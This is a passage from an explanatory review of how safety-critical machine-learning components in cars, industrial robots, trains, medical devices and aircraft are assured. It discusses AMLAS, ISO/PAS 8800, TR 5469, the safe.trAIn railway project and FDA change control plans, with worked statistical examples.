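They also describe a newer system for diagnosing prostate cancer, which is in clinical trials and in use. Deployment revealed that the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. Nobody had foreseen this hazard, and the team had to reopen the hazard analysis. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* makes the related objection that assuring the AI function does not fully deal with how clinicians and software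 work together. Paterson and colleagues agree that AMLAS must be combined with guidance for the whole system.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. These models create their own data as they explore, so plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. The developers do not see the verification plan.

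Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions. In 1,000 internal trials it reached the goal in 60.2 per cent, averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in 7.6 per cent. The developers then passed it to the verifiers, who started it close to the obstacle in 250 trials. In these it reached the goal in only 57.6 per cent and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage, so the vehicle never reached deployment.

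The independent team did its job, but the internal result was weaker than it looked. With 1,000 trials, a score of 60.2 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been below 60. The requirement also limits each mission to 20 steps, and an average of 15.9 does not show that every mission stayed within that limit.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists other published safety cases for learned driving components, including one for trajectory prediction in Baidu's Apollo software. In the conference talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), Murali, a safety engineer at Thales, proposed aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and making it stricter as operators hand over more control.

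### How much evidence is enough

AMLAS is meant to let people judge from an explicit argument whether a component is safe enough. The argument does make some gaps easy to see. If a developer has no evidence that the data is complete, a place in the diagram stays empty. But a document can fill that place even if it describes only three people. The AMLAS patterns set no minimum sample size, no confidence level and no rule for the worst-served group, so SMIRK's construction worker and the delivery vehicle's narrow pass both fit into well-formed arguments.

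Hawkins and colleagues at York treat acceptable risk as an input to AMLAS. Safety engineers take it from existing standards, a comparable system or experts in the field, because the right level differs between a cancer screen and a car. Developers must also justify their data requirements, and can add arguments at marked points for why a reader should have confidence in the data and training.

This is reasonable for the target, because a general method cannot determine how many missed stop signs society will tolerate. But it leaves open how sure an assessor must be that the component has met the target, a question that arises in much the same form in every industry. A pattern could require each numerical claim to include its margin of error, the number of independent cases behind it, and the result for the worst group.

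Paterson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say it is still an open question how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, justify the four data properties from a safety point of view, and monitor whether the evidence stays valid in service. They are running further case studies and welcome independent ones such as SMIRK.

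## Road vehicles and industrial functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its electronics and software working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it, and ISO 26262 is the version for road vehicles. Committees have added documents on machine learning to both families of standards since 2024. For carmakers, ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a complete lifecycle for machine-learning components. For makers of industrial equipment, ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report that helps them work out whether existing standards can cover a component at all.

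### Harm with and without a fault

ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm, E1 to E4) and controllability (how hard the harm is to avoid, C0 to C3). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. If no rating is zero, engineers can add the three numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower total gives QM ("quality management"), meaning no ASIL applies.

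A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun may have no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such cases, along with foreseeable misuse by drivers. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the low sun, and decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, they may accept no more risk than a competent human driver would cause. They then set targets for tests in simulation, on a track and on the road.

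In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show why a car may need both analyses. Their example is a car that can steer itself on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. An ML component checks whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a similar adjacent road for the motorway, the car offers to steer, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.

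Under ISO 26262, this event was rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of 6, which makes it QM. Under ISO 21448, engineers still have to estimate the remaining risk, and reduce it if it is too high, because severity and controllability are both above zero. A team that stopped at the QM rating would miss this step. The rating is also fragile, because an exposure of E3 instead of E2 would have made the event ASIL A.

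### Separate branches for data and AI

Researchers had already proposed two models for fitting neural networks into this kind of engineering. In 2017 Falcini and colleagues proposed a W-model that joined a V for developing data to the V for developing software. The second V in EASA's W-model instead covers putting a trained model on aircraft hardware. Falcini's group also compared deep learning with automotive standards and found gaps concerning both the development process and the product, according to *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019).

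Adler and colleagues looked for methods that could fill such gaps. Standards like ISO 26262 rely on lists of proven engineering methods, and the researchers thought neural networks were where software had been several decades earlier. They started with 885 papers, kept 43, and extracted ten recurring problems and 54 methods. Such a list is useful to an assessor only once someone has established how much each method reduces failures, which they left to later research.

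*AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) treats AI as a third technology beside hardware and software, with methods and metrics for each phase of its development. ISO 26262 already has separate development branches for hardware and software. With a third branch for AI, developers do not have to apply measures designed for code to a network's weights. Engineers still have to integrate the branches, because the finished network runs as software on a chip.

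### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, likewise gives the "AI system" its own lifecycle within the vehicle's. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which can appear sooner than a full standard, and already lists it for revision. It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, focuses on machine learning, and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

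According to the AcademicJobs profile *Simon Burton*, Burton led its development. While that work was under way, Burton (2023) argued in the report *The Path to Safe Machine Learning for Automotive Applications* that carmakers can use machine learning in safety-related functions only if they understand and control the uncertainty in both the specification and the model's performance.

The table lists the main activities, and the last column applies them to the motorway check. That column's entries on requirements, design and safety analysis come from Abbaspour and colleagues, and the others are illustrations.

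| Activity | What developers do | For the motorway check |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety requirements | Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable ones for the AI system | At least 99% correct decisions by day and night |
| Dataset lifecycle | Specify, build, check and maintain the data | Recordings from roads that run beside motorways |
| Design measures | Choose the type of model and the safeguards around it | Satellite positioning, camera and radar together |
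| Verification and validation | Test the model, then the AI system, then the system in the vehicle | Test drives on a road beside a motorway |
| Safety analysis | Trace possible errors to their causes and effects | A tree of causes leading from a collision back to a learning problem |
| Assurance argument | Connect the safety claims to the evidence | A claim that the car rarely offers to steer on the wrong road |
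| Monitoring in use | Look for new risks and respond to them | A count of drivers who take over soon after activation |

Developers also have to justify their confidence in the software tools they use to build the model. They can return to earlier activities, as in the nested-loop model.

### Requirements for the motorway check

Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine AI safety requirements from one vehicle-level requirement, that the car must use several kinds of sensing to make sure it is on a permitted road. Some of the nine come from properties they want the network to have. For robustness, its accuracy must fall by less than 1 per cent when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres. For fairness, its accuracy must differ by no more than 2 per cent between urban, suburban and rural areas.

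Other requirements come from the safety analysis. At least five times a second, the component must calculate its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If the confidence drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow within 100 milliseconds. The remaining requirements deal with known weaknesses, such as outdated maps and sensors that drift out of calibration.

The list shows the derivation clearly, but its numbers are inconsistent. Five scores a second make 180,000 in ten hours. If each one counts as a decision, 99 per cent accuracy allows 1,800 wrong decisions in that time, yet the same requirement allows only one. The network has to stay accurate with a position error of up to 5 metres, but the car recalibrates only when the error exceeds 10 metres, so neither limit covers a slow drift to 8 metres. Another requirement is that the car slow to 10 km/h when it detects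 a faster drift, but slowing to that speed on a motorway could cause a collision.

A safety analysis should find faults like those in the list, which Abbaspour and colleagues present as a proof of concept. They suggest several established techniques for the analysis, including fault trees, which work back from an accident to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from each possible failure to its effects. Developers use the results to change the model, the data or the requirements.

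### The dataset lifecycle

ISO's final draft divides the work on data into seven parts: safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For the motorway check, the safety analysis might show that the recordings contain few ordinary roads next to motorways. Developers could then require recordings from 500 such places, choose the places and seasons, and collect and label the data.

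Verification would confirm that all 500 places are in the data and that their labels are right. Validation would examine whether those places are suitable. If they were all in open country, for instance, the data would contain little information about roads between tall buildings, where satellite positioning is less reliable. Maintenance would update the data when a new road opens.

Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise links in both directions between each AI safety requirement and the data requirements. For example, the 2 per cent limit on regional differences affects how much test data developers need. If accuracy is around 99 per cent everywhere, they need about 3,000 independent road sections from each of two regions to measure the difference to within half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who finds only 200 rural sections can tell that this is too few to show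 that the fairness requirement is met.

### A battery gauge and its monitor

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues examined how an assessor could combine ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800. They work at RISE, the Swedish institute that helped build the SMIRK braking system. Their example is a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the cabin.

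They apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained model and the AI system around it. ISO 26262 covers the rest of the vehicle function and any conventional program inside the AI system, such as one that prepares the inputs. They leave out ISO 21448 because the function has no complex sensors such as cameras.

Their main design measure is a safety cage, a simple conventional program that monitors the network. It reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks any estimate that could lead to dangerous overheating. Engineers can assign the strict safety requirements to this monitor and develop it by established methods. The network still keeps some safety requirements unless the monitor can catch every dangerous failure.

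Skoglund and colleagues tested how the network responds to faulty inputs by fixing individual bits of its voltage, current and temperature readings at 0 or 1. The network had been trained on six discharge cycles, and each reading was a 64-bit number scaled to between 0 and 1. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current and then temperature. When they fixed bits at 0, the temperature readings changed the most but affected the estimate the least, which an engineer could not have predicted from the input data alone.

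How easy a fault is to catch depends on the number format. If the eleventh bit sticks at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which a simple range check would reject. If the tenth bit sticks at 0, a reading of 0.8 becomes 0.05, which passes the range check. To catch that, the monitor would have to compare the reading with other sensors or with earlier values.

The experiment is good evidence that the network needs such checks, but it does not show that the safety cage works, because Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for later. They also measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, although the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. The test data covered only discharging, while overcharging happens when the car is plugged in. Skoglund and colleagues argue that the results still illustrate the risk, since a wrong estimate at the end of a drive may carry over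 into charging.

### From test results to an acceptable risk

Developers build the assurance argument throughout the lifecycle, as they do in AMLAS. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), this work spans the AI system's entire life and combines numerical targets with qualitative reasoning, and someone has to evaluate the result. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example for an object-detection network but does not address every requirement.

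Monitoring continues after release. Manufacturers need procedures for responding to unacceptable risks, and they must have a modified AI system approved again before it returns to service.

The weakest step is connecting the component's results to the risk to people. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper finds that existing standards do not provide this breakdown for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions.

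Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. The motorway check is permitted one wrong decision in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 kilometres. At that rate, the car meets the target only if no more than one wrong decision in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. That may be true, because many wrong decisions would only withhold the feature and drivers would correct others, but showing this requires evidence about drivers that tests of the network cannot provide. Confirming the overall target directly with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million kilometres of driving without an event.

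Burton (2024), in the keynote *Safety under uncertainty*, likewise questioned how much popular machine-learning metrics contribute to a rigorous safety argument.

### Certificates for carmakers' processes

Testing companies began to certify carmakers before these questions were answered. In August 2025, SGS-TÜV Saar awarded Geely Auto what it called the world's first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800. According to SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025), the certificate confirms that Geely's safety process meets the specification. A year later, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its own first certificate, which covers the management processes of Dongfeng Motor's product development and research centre in China.

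Both certificates cover how a company organises its work, not whether a particular network, or a car containing it, is safe. An assessor of a new braking system could take such a certificate as a reason to trust the developer's records, but would still need the test results and safety argument for that system.

### How TR 5469 sorts AI

Industrial standards were slower to accommodate AI. *AI at work* (2021) reports that IEC 61508 mentioned AI for correcting errors and classed it as "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), written to accompany IEC 61508, concluded that developers could not show that AI complied with conventional good practice and would need other safety arguments.

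TR 5469 is a first step towards such arguments. ISO/IEC published it as *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) in January 2024, and India adopted the text unchanged that June. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), contains an example classification with two scales, one of which is the usage level, based on what the AI does. The table illustrates the levels with a warehouse robot that must stop when a person comes near. Only the A1 example comes from TR 5469.

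| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network judges distances in camera images, and the robot stops if something is too close |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network reports that a camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learning tool sets the stopping rules, which engineers then fix in a program |
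| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the robot in busy aisles, so it needs fewer emergency stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network plans delivery routes |

The other scale is the technology class. In Class I, developers can apply existing safety standards in full. In Class II they cannot, but they can find additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, no such methods are known.

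At usage levels A1 to C, developers of Class I technology follow existing standards. For Class II they add suitable requirements, and for Class III the report offers no approach. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes because the safety function does not depend on the AI. The AI may continue to learn in service only at level D.

Different parts of one component can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a network are usually Class I, while a deep network is more likely to be Class II or III. The report also reviews each technique recommended in IEC 61508. Most black-box tests still apply. Coding rules and limits on module size work for the libraries but are difficult to apply to the trained model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system.

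The classification helps developers decide when to abandon an approach, since a Class III network at level A1 makes another approach necessary. It is less helpful for Class II, where the entries for all five usage levels from A1 to C use the same wording, "appropriate set of requirements". Engineers therefore have to work out for themselves how much more evidence a network that stops a robot needs than a tool that suggests tests.

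### A camera that stops a warehouse robot

In the report's example, cameras around the robot send images to a network that estimates the distance to each point. Conventional software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. The network is at level A1. To determine its class, developers list the properties it needs, such as robustness and results that people can interpret. They assign each property to one or more of three stages (acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs), then look for methods and acceptance criteria.

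Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and a person walks towards it at 1.6. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react and another second to brake. The robot covers 0.3 metres while reacting and 0.75 while braking, and the person covers 1.92 metres in those 1.2 seconds. The robot must react when the person is at least 2.97 metres away. If the network may overestimate distances by 10 per cent, the stopping threshold has to be 3.27 metres.

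The network may also miss the person in some images. With ten images a second, each miss delays detection by a tenth of a second, during which the gap shrinks by 0.31 metres. Allowing for two misses in a row raises the threshold to (2.97 + 0.62) × 1.1, or 3.95 metres. A larger threshold is safer for the person but makes the robot stop more often for harmless objects.

Developers can now say what the network must achieve, and the report suggests measuring it for pixels, single images, sequences of images and whole data sets. All four are useful here. Suppose the person fills 1 per cent of an image, and for those pixels the network gives the distance to the wall behind, which is twice as far away. This adds only one percentage point to the average percentage error in distance, so the average over pixels could be good even if the network missed the person completely. Results for single images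 would reveal the failure, and results for sequences would show whether it lasts for more than two images.

The report places the network in Class II because it identifies methods for every property. This criterion is lenient, because Class II is supposed to mean that the methods reduce the risk enough, and a developer cannot know that until the tests are complete. For verification, for example, the suggested evidence includes test plans and rules for when to stop testing, but no error rate.

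Some of the guidance on data becomes stricter across three grades of requirements. At the lowest grade, developers need data for each major risk factor, such as poor light. At the middle grade, they need data for every pair of important factors, such as poor light with a shiny floor. At the highest grade, they set a standard for covering combinations of factors, which may include groups of three, based on the severity of the risk.

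### Keeping the network out of the safety function

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, question whether developers should aim for level A1 at all. They recommend leaving safety to an independent conventional layer, like the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. A mistake by the AI then triggers an unnecessary stop, which is a reliability problem and takes less evidence to manage. The AI can even continue to learn if its developers show that it cannot interfere with the safety layer.

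For the warehouse robot, a laser scanner with simple rules could make the emergency stop while the camera network only slows the robot down. Suppose the scanner fails once in 1,000 stops, and slowing the robot cuts emergency stops from 100 a year to 10. The scanner would then fail about once every 100 years instead of once every 10. If the risk is acceptable only at the lower rate, the network's failure has become critical, and the network no longer meets the description of level C. For the network to stay at level C, the scanner has to be reliable enough for all 100 stops a year.

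This is the best solution where a simple sensor can detect the danger, and it avoids most of the difficulties with Class II. It does not work everywhere, however. For example, a scanner that scans a single horizontal plane would miss a person lying on the floor below that plane. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that cars could keep their lane by following a cable buried in the road, but this would require cables in every road where the feature operates.

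### The successor in three parts

TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. According to slides by the safety consultancy exida (2025), the next version of IEC 61508 is to include the report's content as requirements.

ISO and IEC are also preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, whose three parts will contain requirements, guidance and examples, respectively. They began it as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but deleted that project on 6 May 2024 and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a new project the same day.

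The project page *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, describes three subjects for Part 1: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI tools for designing and verifying safety functions. Developers will have to use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards. The examples, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, are at the committee draft stage, and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

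## Models for components retrained after approval

The process models described so far mostly lead to approval of a frozen model, so a carmaker, for example, needs a new approval after retraining. Developers still have good reasons to retrain. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) lists faults that appear in service, changes in the operating environment, and new legal requirements such as extra test cases. It also reports that railway suppliers update safety software only every several months or years because reassessment takes so long.

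Zeller and colleagues at Siemens designed a process to speed up that reassessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, instead approves some changes in advance. Under both schemes, the model stays frozen between releases, unlike the F-15 network, which learned in flight.

### Three linked cycles for a driverless train

In machine learning operations (MLOps), a team automates the steps from data to a running model and repeats them using feedback from the model in service. Ordinary MLOps includes no safety analysis. The "safe MLOps" process adds it by linking three cycles, two of which follow the European railway safety standard EN 50126.

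| Cycle | Stages | What it supplies to the others |
|---|---|---|
| System engineering | Domain analysis; system specification; detailed architecture; conventional software; integration with the network; simulated tests; tests on the train's hardware; field test; operation | The operational design domain, the architecture and test results |
| Data and training | Data preparation; model design; training; verification of the model | A verified network and its performance figures |
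| Safety engineering | Hazard and risk analysis; failure and deficiency analysis; safety concept; safety case; independent assessment; monitoring in service | Safety requirements, a decision on release, and data for the next round |

Suppose a driverless train encounters heaps of cleared snow beside the track in its first winter, and its network keeps reporting them as obstacles. The monitor flags the images as unfamiliar and stores them. Developers label the images, retrain the network and test it on its own. They then combine it with the conventional software and test the combined system in simulation, then on the train's hardware, then on a track. The field test begins in shadow mode, in which the new version processes live sensor data but does not control the train. The new version gets control of the brakes only after it has performed well in shadow mode.

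The cause determines how far back the developers have to go. If the operational design domain already included snow, they can start with the data. Otherwise, they have to extend the domain and repeat the hazard analysis, because the safety requirements may change.

An independent assessor reviews the safety case before each release, so each release still needs a new approval. The process is meant to have the evidence ready sooner. Zeller and colleagues left open how an assessor could reuse earlier results when only part of the system has changed.

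### Which evidence the pipeline regenerates

Siemens and 15 partners tried the process in safe.trAIn, a German government-funded project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. They built a prototype that detects people and large obstacles in front of a regional train.

The slides *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) describe an automated pipeline that checks for changes, fetches the data sets, trains, evaluates and verifies the network, and publishes it with a record of how it was made. Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), describes how a change to the model also updates the affected parts of the safety case. The partners automatically produced validation reports for two components, the track detector and one that combines data from several sensors. Another partner, bridgefield, reports building a platform that digitally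 signs its evaluation reports, so an assessor can tell whether anyone has altered them (*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*).

The partners organised the evidence around 22 "AI safety concerns", such as wrong labels or poor robustness. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) explains which of these concerns the pipeline could handle. The pipeline can regenerate many of the training curves, performance figures, robustness tests and data checks, but an expert has to interpret the charts it draws for some of the data checks. People still have to review the choice of data sources and the design of the model, although the pipeline can produce part of the paperwork.

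The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns:

- the difference between synthetic and real data
- unreliable behaviour in rare cases
- the model's uncertainty
- drift, meaning gradual change in the data after release

The project automated much of the work that follows a decision to retrain, but it did not demonstrate how to detect on the train that retraining was necessary. This is a serious gap in a process built around retraining, because a monitor has to detect changed conditions before anyone starts the next round. Methods for doing this were available, but the project had not applied them to its train.

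### How the railway project ended

The target was to fail in no more than about 1 per cent of encounters with an obstacle, a rate the partners considered as good as a human driver's. To confirm this with 95 per cent confidence, a team needs 299 independent encounters without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The team would need new evidence like this for each retrained version.

TÜV NORD reports in *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* that the prototype fell short of the required detection range of 600 metres. The range needs to be about that long because a train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared takes about 556 metres to stop.

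Röhrig (2025), in *sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, reports TÜV Rheinland's assessment of the example safety case. Detection was not yet good enough for the intended use, and the safety case was unconvincing in many respects, including the choice of thresholds and whether the tests were representative. Nobody had examined whether the training tools were dependable. Röhrig still considered the method promising if developers applied it more fully and precisely. The TÜV companies' criticism is more credible than their optimism because both were partners in the project.

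The doubts about thresholds also limit automation. A pipeline can compare every new version with a threshold within hours, but if nobody has justified the threshold, each result is weak evidence. Röhrig also found that assessing such a system depends more on expert judgement about the particular case than on checking conformity with rules. Assessment could therefore become the slowest step in a process designed for frequent releases.

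The current railway software standard, EN 50716, advises against machine learning at SIL 1 through SIL 4. Later projects have also been cautious. Siemens Mobility's AutomatedTrain uses no AI to detect obstacles. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that the project has moved a driverless train into and out of service on an open network. RemODtrAIn, which builds on AutomatedTrain, uses AI obstacle detection as a support system in depots, according to Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025).

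### Approving changes before they happen

A predetermined change control plan is part of a manufacturer's application to market a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in the plan without a new application for each one. Vecchione names the plan's three parts in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software functions*. The table applies these parts to a hypothetical program that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung so that a radiologist looks at them sooner.

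| Part | Contents | X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Each specific change the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the network to find more collapsed lungs, including on images from portable bedside machines |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change | Data sources, training method, test set, thresholds and a notice to hospitals |
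| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | More cases found, but a risk of missing ones the approved version finds |

The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan's modification protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. A planned change should normally keep the device within its intended use. A company whose program helps radiologists detect collapsed lungs on X-rays could therefore improve its accuracy or add compatible X-ray machines under the plan. It would need a new submission to detect a different disease, or to let the program rule out a collapsed lung without a radiologist. It would generally also need one to change the plan itself, for example to lower a performance threshold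 after a disappointing test.

The FDA released the guidance as a draft in April 2023, finalized it in December 2024, and issued the current version in August 2025. Its recommendations are not binding. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance applies to all three main routes to the US market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

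In the railway process, an assessor reviews each new version before release. The FDA instead assesses the manufacturer's plan for updating the model and leaves the manufacturer to test each retrained version. The FDA's approach therefore relies on the tests in the plan to catch a bad update.

### Two retrained versions of the X-ray program

Suppose the test set has 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung, including 200 from bedside machines, and 2,000 X-rays without one. The approved version detects 920 of the collapsed lungs. After the company retrains the network, the new version detects 940 but fails to meet two of the protocol's four thresholds.

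| Measure | Threshold | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found | At least 92% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| X-rays without one correctly left unflagged | At least 90% | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| Collapsed lungs found on bedside X-rays | At least 86% | 84.0% | 91.0% |
| Cases found by the approved version but missed by the new one | At most 2% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

The approved version found 176 of the 200 bedside cases, and the retrained version found 168. Hospitals use bedside machines for patients too ill to move, so losing accuracy on these cases is serious. The company cannot release the retrained version under its plan, so the approved one stays in use.

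The company then collects more bedside X-rays and retrains the model. The next version meets all four thresholds on a new test set of the same size. The company can release it without a new submission, recording the results and telling hospitals what has changed.

### Wearing out a test set

The company needed a new test set because the developers had changed the training data in response to results on the old one, as had happened with the ship's exhaust network. The problem is much larger for a device that its maker retrains every year for ten years. The test set gradually becomes part of the development data, even if no test image ever enters the training set.

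The damage depends on how much the developers learn from each test. Suppose they learn only whether a version passed. They test one first version. The second can be one of two models, depending on whether the first passed, and the third can be one of four. Over *k* tests, at most 2ᵏ − 1 different models could come up. Hoeffding's inequality covers all of them, with 95 per cent confidence and a margin of ε, if the number of independent test images *n* satisfies

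*n* ≥ ln(2(2ᵏ − 1)/0.05) / (2ε²).

If each test reports only "pass" or "fail", one test set of 13,275 images is enough for ten tests with a margin of two percentage points. Ten separate test sets with the same overall guarantee would need 7,490 images each, or 74,900 in total.

The saving disappears if the developers see exact scores. Each test then has *n* + 1 possible results instead of two, so the same argument requires about 138,000 images, more than ten fresh sets would need. If the developers also see which images the network got wrong, the argument gives no useful guarantee. Developers rarely exploit a test set as thoroughly as this worst case assumes, but an assessor who has only their final score cannot tell how much they exploited it.

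A separate team should therefore hold the test data, as AMLAS requires, and the protocol should limit how many times that team may use them. The team can log every attempt, report only pass or fail, and give detailed results on a different set that developers may study freely. It can replace some of the test images after each release, which also keeps the set up to date with new machines and patients. Another method, borrowed from research on data privacy, adds random noise to the reported scores so that developers cannot tune a model to individual test cases.

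The safe.trAIn pipeline shows how easily the separation between training and test data can fail. The slides on the pipeline include a step that stores data points with bad predictions and another that loads them again. This is a sensible way to find useful training examples in data from service. If the points came from the test set, however, the next version would be trained on data also used to test it.

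### New errors behind a better average

The first retrained version of the X-ray program found 50 collapsed lungs that the approved version had missed, but it missed 30 that the approved version had found, for a net gain of 20. Machine-learning researchers call the 30 new mistakes negative flips. They can do more harm than an equal number of old mistakes, because radiologists may have learned to trust the program on those cases.

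Programmers of conventional software test for such regressions too, but they can usually correct one branch of a program and leave the rest alone. Training adjusts weights that affect the outputs for many inputs. TÜV Rheinland encountered this problem in safe.trAIn, where the safety report gained an additional section, numbered 2½, on the uncertainties of machine learning. According to Röhrig, the section focuses particularly on dangerous faults that testers have found but developers cannot correct without unwanted side effects.

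Chance also causes some flips. If the two versions were equally good, the 80 changed answers would split about evenly, and the difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of √80, or 8.9. The actual difference of 20 is more than twice that, so the overall improvement is probably real. On bedside X-rays the new version gained 12 cases and lost 20, a difference of only 1.4 standard deviations, so the decline could be due to chance. If the pattern continued, about twice as many bedside X-rays would be enough to tell. Until then the company should not release the new version, because it has to show that the update is safe.

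A limit on negative flips, like the 2 per cent in the example, can reveal new errors that an average hides. The limit should apply when each new version is compared with the FDA-approved version as well as with the previous one. If a plan allowed every update to be one percentage point worse than its predecessor, five updates could take the program from 92 to 87 per cent without breaking the rule.

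Developers can also keep a library of cases that no version may miss, such as large collapsed lungs that can kill within minutes. They can reuse this library any number of times if they treat it as a minimum check, not an estimate of accuracy. During training, they can penalize the new network for errors on examples that the old one got right. This reduces these errors, called negative flips, but a large penalty leaves the network less freedom to improve.

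Shadow mode offers a last check before release. The company could run both versions in a few hospitals, show radiologists only the approved version's results, and have specialists examine the X-rays on which the two disagree. If the versions agree on 97 per cent of images, the specialists review only 3 in 100. They would find most of the regressions, but none of the mistakes that both versions make.

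### A proposal for continuous assurance in aviation

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), from the University of the Witwatersrand, proposes extending aircraft certification into service. It keeps the existing standards for systems, software and hardware, follows the draft ARP6983 for developing the ML component, and adds monitoring at three levels. At the lowest level, monitoring tracks the model's performance and checks for drift in its data. At system level, people supervise the most critical operations and can intervene. At aircraft level, engineers combine reports from a whole fleet to find trends.

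For a network that recognises runways, the lowest level might detect that one aircraft's images have become blurred. Fleet data could show whether the cause is one dirty lens or a new type of camera on 50 aircraft. The findings can lead to a request for retraining, a design change or a report to the authority.

The study interviewed six specialists in aerospace and machine learning, who all saw a need for continuous monitoring. One suggested a permanent "assurance auditor", and another wanted to begin with models that do not learn in service. Six people recruited through professional networks are enough to suggest ideas but not to show that the industry agrees.

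The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has piloted it. It sets no threshold for drift, no rule for protecting test data and no limit on new errors. It also does not specify which retrained models an airline could install without a new approval, whereas the FDA's plans do specify this for medical devices. The study discusses a 2025 framework by Christensen and colleagues that adds rapid update cycles to EASA's W-shaped process. It repeats their warning that certification is designed for fixed requirements and that aircraft hardware cannot change as often as software. A retrained network that no longer fits the installed processor would need a hardware change as well as a new safety case.

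## One runway detector under each process model

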